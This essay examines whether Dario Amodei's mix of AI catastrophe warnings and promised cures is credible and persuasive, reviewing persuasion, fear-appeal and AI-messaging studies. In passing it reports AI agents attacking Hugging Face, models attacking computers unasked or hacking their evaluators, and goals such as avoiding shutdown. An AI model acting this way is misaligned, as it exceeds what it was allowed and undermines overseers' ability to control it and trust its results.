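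In the best-known demonstration, from 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a criminal argue for stronger law enforcement. He was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, but much less so when he argued for the side that suited criminals. Wood cites the experiment along with eight others, the oldest from 1942. In general, speakers in these studies who argued against expectation seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial than speakers who said what people expected, and they changed more minds.

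The effect doesn't always appear. In one study that Wood mentions, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. If the same is true of Amodei, praising AI does him little harm.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasons in a 1978 experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. The company could risk financial trouble by making major changes or risk permanently polluting a river by making gradual ones. The researchers worded the problem so that participants began with no preference. Participants then read part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side. Some learned whether he had worked with industry or with environmental interests. Others learned whether he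 was speaking to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the facts accurately, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he was addressing environmentalists, participants thought he was insincere and suspected him of a reporting bias, or saying what suits the occasion. In both cases he persuaded people less than a lawyer whose speech went against his background or his audience.

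Amodei's warnings surprise listeners who see him as a salesman, and his promises surprise those who see him as a doomer. The promises should therefore make the warnings more believable mainly to the second group, because a man who expects AI to eliminate most cancer doesn't obviously dislike it. The first group learns nothing from the promises, since any seller would make them.

An experiment about a lawyer and a river is weak evidence of how people judge Amodei's warnings. Wood also reasoned that when a position is too far from what listeners already believe, they will attribute it to bias whatever the speaker's background. The idea that AI could cause human extinction is that far from what many people believe, so they may give Amodei no credit for warning of it against his own interest.

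### Admitting the other side

Amodei's essays also resemble what researchers call a two-sided message, one that gives points against its own case as well as for it. A refutational two-sided message also answers the points against. *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* pooled the early experiments and found that refutational two-sided messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then two-sided messages without refutation.

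In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled a larger set of 107 comparisons, with 20,111 participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed it in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and found that, on average, one-sided and two-sided messages persuade equally well. The mean correlation was −0.002, where zero means no difference. If half of all listeners were persuaded, that would be roughly 49.9% of those who heard the two-sided version and 50.1% of those who heard the one-sided version.

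Results vary widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that the next similar study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273. By the same rough conversion, the two-sided version could lose by 36% to 64% or win by 64% to 36%. Leaving the objections unanswered does lower persuasiveness, but the correlation is no worse than −0.049, or about 48% against 52%. They found the same pattern for most of the 30 choices of wording and format they examined, so the order of Amodei's paragraphs probably doesn't matter very much.

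Studies of advertising, including a 2006 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend, have linked two-sided messages, which mention a product's drawbacks as well as its benefits, with greater credibility. *Understanding two‐sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007) compared several explanations of how such messages work. A simple one based on attribution, in which consumers ask why a seller would admit a drawback, held up well across studies. A seller can earn trust this way and still not make the sale, because the admission also gives people a reason not to buy.

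Most two-sided advertisements concede something minor. A paint maker might admit that its paint comes in only six colors and then boast that it lasts twenty years. Amodei concedes that his industry's product might bring down civilization, so studies of these advertisements are a poor guide to how people will respond to his warning.

In the benefits essay, Amodei argues for AI's promise but leaves the chief objection, misalignment, almost entirely unanswered. In the pacing essays, he argues for slowing down and answers the objection that delay postpones the benefits, saying that a slower pace can still deliver them. If the pooled results apply to him at all, the pacing essays should do slightly better than a bare warning, and the benefits essay slightly worse than plain praise.

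### Does a warning cost an AI company anything?

In most industries, a company obviously hurts itself by warning about its own product. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford warning in a slick report that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" car companies exist. Newport calls the scenario absurd and says that some AI companies communicate in exactly this way, which he calls "doom trolling".

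If Ford published a report warning that its cars were dangerous, people would believe it, because Ford would lose customers. Critics of Anthropic think AI is different because a warning about its danger is also a boast. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, a company that says its product could wipe out humanity is also saying that its work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. The warning also supports Anthropic's bet that careful developers should be at the front.

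In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings can work as advertising even if they are true and not intended that way.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a seller privately believes his product is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that sellers who believe this warn the public 60% of the time. If warnings drive customers away, sellers who think their product is safe will hardly ever give one, say 5% of the time. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the odds at

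1/3 × 60/5 = 4,

or an 80% chance that the seller means it. If danger attracts investors, sellers who think their product is safe might warn 40% of the time. The odds are then

1/3 × 60/40 = 1/2,

or a 33% chance, barely higher than before. Praise for the product hardly changes the odds in either case, because nearly every seller praises what he sells.

Some dangers make better advertisements than others. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to thieves, but also to a bank that wants to repair its own systems. When Amodei warned in June about what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security, he was also describing something that many companies would pay for. But an office that wants help with its invoices has good reason to avoid a model that attacks computers nobody asked it to attack, or tries to hack whatever is judging its work.

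So warnings about losing control of AI should hurt an AI company more than warnings about its strength. Amodei's reasons for slowing down in September included one of each. His main example of lost control came from a rival, the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a company can describe a rival's accident with little harm to itself. But he also wrote that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that admission is harder to explain as salesmanship.

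Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In them, companies offered to organize book clubs and write children's fan letters. They seem to avoid talk of catastrophe in their commercials, which is odd if they think it sells. Such talk may still impress investors, who care more about how large the business could become than about whether the product helps with everyday tasks.

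Seymour goes further and disputes the danger itself. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers notice a pattern in a model's behavior, call it a goal, and then wrongly treat it as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a fair caution against reading long-term plans into a model's behavior. But a miswired thermostat can overheat a house without having any goals, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

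Quartz called the timing of the risk essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic released an update connected with Claude on the same day. That is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies release updates often. Quartz also counted the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times in the essay, which is stronger evidence. Amodei uses the phrase there to describe a threat that a national security adviser should fear, but it would also suit an advertisement, and he had used it in the benefits essay to describe what would cure cancer.

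### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic was reportedly preparing to describe to investors a market of more than $30 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. That figure makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the work people now do. Investors who believe it must also believe much of what Amodei says about AI's power, in both his promises and his warnings.

Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. But its November 2 securities filing, which Fortune covered that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, though revenue had risen to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the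 third quarter's rate.

These figures support the cynics and Amodei about equally. A company that owes so much has to persuade people that its product will become far more valuable, and talk of a technology that could reshape or end the world may help. But it also needs to grow very fast, and Amodei was asking for a slowdown weeks before the filing. If governments had done what he asked, Anthropic's plans would have been among the first to suffer.

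Amodei did ask every leading company to slow down, though, and if they all do, none loses customers to a faster rival. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. That test is a little unfair, since delaying a share sale wouldn't by itself make any model safer. It is fairer to ask how going public will affect his later decisions, because outside shareholders will expect growth and may not be patient with a chief executive who holds a model back.

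### Rules that suit the company

The charge of regulatory capture, that Amodei's warnings lead to rules which hurt Anthropic's competitors, doesn't depend on whether danger attracts customers.

Trent describes a loop in which a company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous capable models are, demands rules that only a handful of companies can afford to follow, and calls the result prudence. He points out that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a firm commitment to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic said that less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped alone. Trent reads this as a decision to keep racing while asking the state to make the race look like a safety program. He is especially hard on Amodei's proposal that AI companies in democracies agree, with governments' help, on limits to their speed. He calls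 this "a cartel with a chaplain", since competitors would be settling among themselves how fast to improve a product.

Some of this is persuasive. Anthropic was ahead at the time, and a general limit on the pace of AI development would tend to keep it there. Its promise to pause made its warnings more believable because keeping that promise would have required a sacrifice. Withdrawing the promise was bound to make the warnings less believable.

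Trent is less convincing on small companies. He says that a $100 million training run is a negligible expense for Anthropic but would kill a startup, and that New York's RAISE Act was designed around such thresholds. But a law with a threshold like that exempts smaller companies, as do the revenue exemptions in the RAISE Act and SB 53. The firms with the most to fear are those just large enough to be covered, and Trent doesn't name any.

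Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage over the other AI giants. But Trent reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. They would be unlikely to welcome a plan that mainly helped Anthropic against them. Their agreement fits better with Trent's suspicion that the plan protects all the established companies, and it also fits the possibility that they think the danger is real.

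Karpf's strongest objection is practical and concerns the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors have power only because the government requires them to be there and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he says, and someone who sits beside its staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed.

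Amodei wants a law, so he isn't leaving everything to the industry. But a law wouldn't solve the problem of evaluators' pay unless the government employed them itself and paid them enough to stay. Anthropic could make its warnings more believable by supporting rules that are plainly bad for Anthropic. Karpf mentions one possibility from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

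### Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He separates three plots that people attribute to the companies. In the first, they exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. In the second, they want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture. He says all three are clearly false and gives three reasons.

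First, experts with no AI product to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The median answer in a 2023 survey was 5%, so the figure seems to depend on the year or the question, though either one is alarming.

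Alexander also mentions the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Yann LeCun, the one of the three who runs an AI company, isn't worried. His company is worth $3 billion.

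Several people risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. Their warnings went against their financial interests, so by the logic of the 1966 experiment they deserve more trust than Amodei's.

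Alexander's second reason is that the heads of the companies were worried before they ran them. On October 27, 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. The record is 62 pages long. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety. His safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, with a third member about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and he hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes The New Yorker's account of a presentation in which Hedley suggested that AI companies form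 a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

The September 2026 plan is recognizably the same idea. In 2017 Amodei had no lead to protect and no shares in Anthropic to sell, and by Alexander's account he usually lost these arguments with Brockman. It is hard to see what he stood to gain from arguing.

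Third, Alexander says that if the plots were real they would be "incredibly dumb". Events since January partly support him. The warnings haven't won Anthropic support in the White House, and Trent reports that when the government applied export controls to Anthropic's own models, LeCun said the fear-mongering had finally paid off. If the warnings were meant to help Anthropic sell more AI abroad, they were a bad plan. On the other hand, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while its chief executive was giving these warnings, so they can't have frightened many customers away.

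### Sincere people with interests

Alexander's reply is very strong on Amodei's sincerity, because Amodei can't have taken up a belief in 2013 to raise the price of shares in a company founded in 2021. But the better critics had already granted that he was sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that people like Coxon speak in good faith, Karpf believes that Amodei believes what he says, and Serazio thinks a warning can be both honest and an advertisement. Alexander refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger but does less to answer the claim that they benefit from it.

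A sincere warning can also be wrong. In the 1978 experiment, participants thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere, but they still discounted what he said. Amodei's long record can have the same effect. A sceptic may conclude that he made up his mind about superintelligence in 2013, before anyone had built anything like it, and has interpreted everything since in light of that belief. The survey answers this sceptic better than Amodei's biography does. Even so, the researchers in it were forecasting, and those who are independent of the companies may not be independent of one another, since many may have been influenced by the same few writers.

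Self-interest can also influence which of their honest beliefs people act on. The outside experts Alexander cites confirm that there is a danger, but not that a careful company can make it very small, which is the belief that justifies Anthropic's existence. Coxon's resignation suggests that he doubted a careful company could do this. Amodei's reassurance is therefore the part of his message that most needs support from disinterested people, and Alexander's evidence doesn't support it.

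The promises need outside support too. Amodei's interest in medicine also predates Anthropic, but that isn't evidence that AI will cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years. His worry about "talking your book" fits these experiments, because listeners who think like the participants should discount his praise of AI the most.

### How focus groups heard the promises

Message tests from the summer of 2026 suggest that a seller who warns about his product is believed. The research firm Engagious held focus groups on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two kinds of script, one arguing for safety rules on AI and a "techno-optimistic"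 one opposing them.

Participants didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid gains in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The claims about health and longevity are close to what Amodei promises in the benefits essay.

The first safety script relied on the sellers' own warnings, telling participants that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, were worried. Engagious found it "fairly convincing" to liberals but not to conservatives.

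For the August groups, Engagious removed the three men and described the Hugging Face incident instead. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. An event has no motive, so listeners had no reason to discount it. But the incident may not account for all of the improvement, because Engagious also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood.

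Engagious also doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part, and it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the effects were. Focus groups are too small to represent the public. The firm seems to have been looking for the best way to argue for regulation, and it describes the optimists' claims as "miraculous". Whoever wrote the losing, optimistic script may have put less effort into it than Amodei put into his 14,000 words and list of reasons. That script also didn't come from someone who had warned of catastrophe, so the tests don't show whether participants would have found the cures more believable from Amodei, or his warnings less believable after hearing about the cures.

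## What experiments show about mixing fear and hope

Amodei says fear can motivate people but they also need hope. Health researchers have tested a similar idea since the 1950s to learn why one person who reads a frightening message about cancer goes to the doctor and another stops reading. In their experiments, however, hope usually means the belief that a remedy works. Experiments on AI messages are newer and fewer, and none tests a message exactly like Amodei's essays.

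### When fear works

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known theory of how people respond to frightening messages, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people weigh up the threat and then ask whether they can do anything about it. If the threat looks serious and the remedy looks good, they deal with the danger, for instance by booking a vaccination. If the threat looks serious but nothing seems to help, they deal with their fear instead. They may then avoid the message, reject it or play the danger down, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

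Efficacy, the belief that one can act effectively, has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a remedy works, for example that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out, for example by getting to a clinic.

The theory gives some support to Amodei's complaint about fatalism. Someone who hears that AI will probably kill everyone, and that nobody can stop it, has a strong motive to dismiss the danger as science fiction. So does someone who hears Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy and thinks governments will never agree to it.

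The promised cures have no obvious place in the theory, because a cure for cancer doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI and comes from the same technology as the danger. Seat belt campaigners can acknowledge the benefits of driving, since a belt makes driving safer without reducing its benefits, but anti-smoking campaigners would be unwise to begin with how pleasant a cigarette is. Amodei thinks AI is like driving. For a reader who thinks safety means giving up the cures, AI is more like smoking, and the promises become a reason to put up with the danger.

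### Sixty years of frightening messages

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

The frightening messages worked, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message ended up more persuaded than about 61% of the people who didn't. Messages that also said the remedy worked, or that people could carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43 (67%), compared with 0.21 (58%) for messages that said neither.

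Frightening messages worked better with hope of this kind, but they also had some effect without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. These results count against strict readings of both Witte's theory, in which fear without a remedy does harm, and Amodei's remark that fear is not enough.

The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes from comparing results across many experiments, and messages with a hopeful statement may have differed in other ways too. Results from single experiments go in both directions. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had almost no effect when it offered little efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it offered a lot (0.81). In a much smaller 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the message with no efficacy statement had the largest effect of the four (1.42).

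In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked at the two parts of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages worked better when they told people the remedy was effective. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference. These results don't independently confirm the earlier findings, since most of the experiments came from the earlier pool and Albarracín worked on both papers.

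The distinction matters for Amodei because he mostly offers response efficacy, the assurance that a remedy works. He argues that careful training, outside testing and a slower pace can make the risk very small, but he gives ordinary readers almost nothing to do. On Bigsby and Albarracín's result, that may not weaken his message much. It may matter more for him than for a vaccination campaign, because people already know how to get a vaccine but don't know how to slow down an AI company.

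Another result bears on the dispute over how bluntly to talk about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones. The difference in effect was −0.05, with an uncertainty range of −0.34 to 0.24. Mowshowitz, who wants plainer speech, could point out that the extra fright did no clear harm, though Amodei could reply that it did no clear good either.

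Messages that stressed both the severity of a harm and the audience's own risk had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed only severity, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Amodei's warnings are mostly about harm to countries and civilization. The personal stories in his pacing essays are about illness, so his most personal material supports his case for AI's benefits.

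These findings come from messages about familiar dangers, such as smoking, driving and HIV, that the audience can usually do something about. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. Even in medicine, people still disagree about whether frightening messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

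### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a large, slow and disputed danger that no reader can stop alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each person randomly received one message or, for comparison, a passage of literature. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions.

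The researchers then measured people's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and work on a dull task that funded tree planting. The task was to search through numbers for particular combinations, and each page people finished paid for one tree, up to eight pages.

The gloomy message raised information sharing by 12.1%, the most of the 11, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change.

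The tree result is weaker evidence against the messages than it seems. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so some people may have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five other messages increased planting.

The loss of policy support among doubters should also be treated with caution, because the researchers hadn't asked people about their beliefs beforehand and had to estimate who the doubters were.

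Messages closer to hope did slightly better at raising support for climate policy. A message about the power of collective action raised support among people with modest to high belief in climate change, but had little effect on sceptics. In the most effective intervention, people wrote a letter to a child who would read it in the future, which raised support by only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Average support was already about 72, which left limited room to raise it.

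If people respond to AI warnings the same way, frightening posts should spread fast and change few votes. Coxon's resignation post was widely read, which fits the first prediction. No one in the climate experiment read a gloomy message and a hopeful one together, so the results don't show whether adding hope would have offset the gloomy message's negative effect on doubters.

### The closest experiment on AI

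The study closest to Amodei's question is a survey for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna, who gave only a first name, posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey dates from 2023 or 2024, since its questions copy a 2023 poll and readers of the post were discussing the upcoming US presidential election.

Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

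The hope in this experiment was that action works. None of the articles was meant to promote the cures and growth that Amodei promises, so the experiment did not test his benefits essay.

The fearful article had the biggest effect on how large people thought the risk was, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. People rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Compared with the control group, the fearful article cut the share who rated it extremely low by two thirds and raised the share who rated it extremely high from 2% to 9%, or from roughly 6 people to 27 in groups of about 300.

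Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect. This is the experiment's best evidence for Amodei's instinct that readers lose trust in a writer who offers only alarm.

All three articles raised support, relative to the control group, for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The hopeful article raised it most, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Feeling hopeful didn't explain that article's lead. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work and to find the article credible, and people who felt more afraid were also more supportive. This is roughly what Witte's theory predicts.

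Johanna also asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The fearful article had the strongest effect on this question. Fear made people more favorable to a pause, and hope made them less so. Women and older people were also more likely to support one.

People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were more willing than the control group to look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were small, and any strong emotion seemed to increase people's willingness.

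The pattern is convenient for Amodei, who wants rules on AI but not a pause. Someone who wanted to stop AI altogether, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would do better to use the fearful article.

Johanna warned readers that the work was "highly imperfect" and had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to inform the public about AI risk, also pointed out that there was only one article of each kind, so something other than the emotion might explain the differences.

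The groups were also small for the question. With 300 people in each, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if the difference is at least

2.8 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations.

In the health research, hopeful statements had an effect of about 0.22, so the experiment could have missed a benefit from hope of that size.

### Praise and warnings, one at a time

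In a larger American experiment in May 2024, researchers did test messages about AI's benefits. One group of 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another 877 people read an article of similar length on what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

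The warning changed people's views more than the praise did. On seven-point scales, the praise made people 0.40 points more positive about AI's effects on daily life, while the warning made them 0.80 points more negative. The warning also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The praise did not measurably lower that support, although the researchers had expected it to.

That last result matters most here, because one fear about Amodei's promises is that they will make people care less about regulation. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a drop of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so if praise did reduce demand for regulation, the effect was small.

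Nobody read both articles. A rough guess at what would have happened is to add the two effects together:

| Seven-point scale | Praise only | Warning only | Both, if the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 | About +0.21 |

If this guess is right, people who read both would be more worried than the control group but less worried than people who read only the warning, and would want regulation about as much as the warning-only group. Johanna's mixed article fits this guess because it fell between the other two on perceived risk, though it used another kind of hope.

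Real readers may not simply add up the arguments. They might trust a writer more, or less, for making both arguments, and this design couldn't detect either reaction. The warnings were also milder than Amodei's. They concerned surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, not the end of civilization.

The warning also caused a 0.22-point drop in people's confidence that science can solve problems. Amodei's hopes depend on public support for science, so warning about AI might weaken the case for the cures he promises, and promising cures might weaken the warning.

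### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

Critics of warnings like Amodei's often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim between February and June 2024 in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each person saw five items about existential risk, five about present dangers, five about AI's benefits, or none.

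The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It's notable that reading only five headlines had any effect.

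The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline reliable and the effect disappeared in the third. Whichever headlines they saw, people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

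*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. That open question is the relevant one for Amodei, who writes partly for regulators. Hoes and Gilardi did include headlines about benefits, but they never combined them with warnings.

People may believe a warning and still not care enough to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four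 of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Of the six themes, jobs came first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was also last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

A ranking like this can't show that warnings of extinction fail. If a message about jobs persuades 30% of people and one about extinction persuades 20%, the jobs message ranks higher, but both have worked. The study also had no control group, and Trippenbach and colleagues weren't neutral, since they set out to find ways to mobilize the public on AI risk.

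Their explanation is also shaky. They suggest people shut out messages that remind them of death, but admit they inferred this from other fields and didn't test it. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' pool, 89 samples had read messages containing the word "death". When researchers measured the results on the same day, those messages were less effective than others (0.16 against 0.34) but still worked.

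A simpler explanation is that people respond to harm they can picture happening to someone they know. If so, readers may remember Amodei's promise better than his warning, because a parent's illness is much easier to picture than a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet.

### A hopeful message that faded

The British evidence on benefits is less favourable to his approach. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, combines focus groups with a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025. In dial tests like Engagious's, people scored five recorded messages about AI policy from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness, then gave each a considered score afterwards.

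The message closest to a promise of benefits was that Britain could become a leader in trusted AI through innovation, with clear rules matched to the risks. It scored highest after ten seconds, at 62.5. It finished on 68.7, but its considered score, once people had thought about it, was 67.1, the lowest of the five. A demand for payment for artists whose work AI companies use reached 75.4, and a call for an independent regulator reached 72.7.

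The message about long-term danger, which asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, had the worst opening, at 53.9, and briefly sank to 49.7 just after it ended, but then recovered. Among the group the researchers call Alarmed Populists, who make up about a fifth of the public and are nearly all worried about AI, it got a considered score of 77, while the innovation message got 61.

People divided over the innovation message on reflection. Support went from 65 to 75 in the group that most likes business and markets, and from 64 to 61 in the most worried group. The researchers write that support collapses on reflection, but that is too strong for the public as a whole, since the overall fall is 1.6 points and the scores before and after reflection come from different questions.

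Their explanation is that the message named nobody responsible, described no concrete harm and offered no clear remedy. That may be right, but there were only five messages, and they differed in subject as well as structure. People may simply care more about artists than about growth.

Growth is also a different promise from a cure for cancer. Health care was one of only five areas out of 18 in which more Britons expected AI to do good than harm, so promises like Amodei's might have lasted better. People would still be suspicious about who benefits, since 68% thought AI would mainly help the wealthiest households and corporations.

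The catastrophe argument met resistance in the focus groups too. One participant called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the Y2K panic. Another said, "you can just turn it off". A warning this easy to dismiss needs to address such objections, and Amodei's longer essays have room to do so.

The survey also found that 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% didn't trust the government to control it. On Witte's theory, these people see a threat but feel little efficacy, so a writer who wants them to act should spend most of his effort explaining why the remedy would work.

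The researchers' first recommendation to campaigners is still to begin with a positive picture of how people's lives could be better, and then to name who is making the choices and what should change. Amodei's pacing essays follow something like this order. However, the researchers recommend casting a handful of American technology billionaires as the villains, so the head of an American AI company is an awkward person to deliver the message.

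### The missing speaker

The studies differ in what they mean by hope, and only some of them put it in the same message as fear.

| Research | The hope it tested | Fear and hope in one message? |
|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | That a remedy works, or that people can carry it out | Yes, in 92 of the samples |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | That people acting together can succeed | No |
| Johanna | That people are making progress on AI's risks | Yes, in the mixed article |
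| American experiment, May 2024 | That AI will improve health, work, safety and education | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | That AI will bring benefits | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None; all six themes were risks | No |
| *UK Compass* | That innovation and growth will help Britain | Partly; the growth message also mentioned risk rules |

Amodei pairs warnings of catastrophe with promises of cures, but none of these experiments tested that combination. In the experiments on AI, participants read articles, headlines or slogans, but none of the experiments tested whether people responded differently when told that the text came from the chief executive of an AI company.

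Health researchers have sometimes varied the speaker. In a 2012 experiment by Umeh, included in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, a frightening message had an effect of 0.06 from a source with low credibility and 0.25 from one with high credibility. With 134 people in each comparison, that difference could be chance. If it's real, the speaker's credibility matters about as much as adding a remedy to the message.

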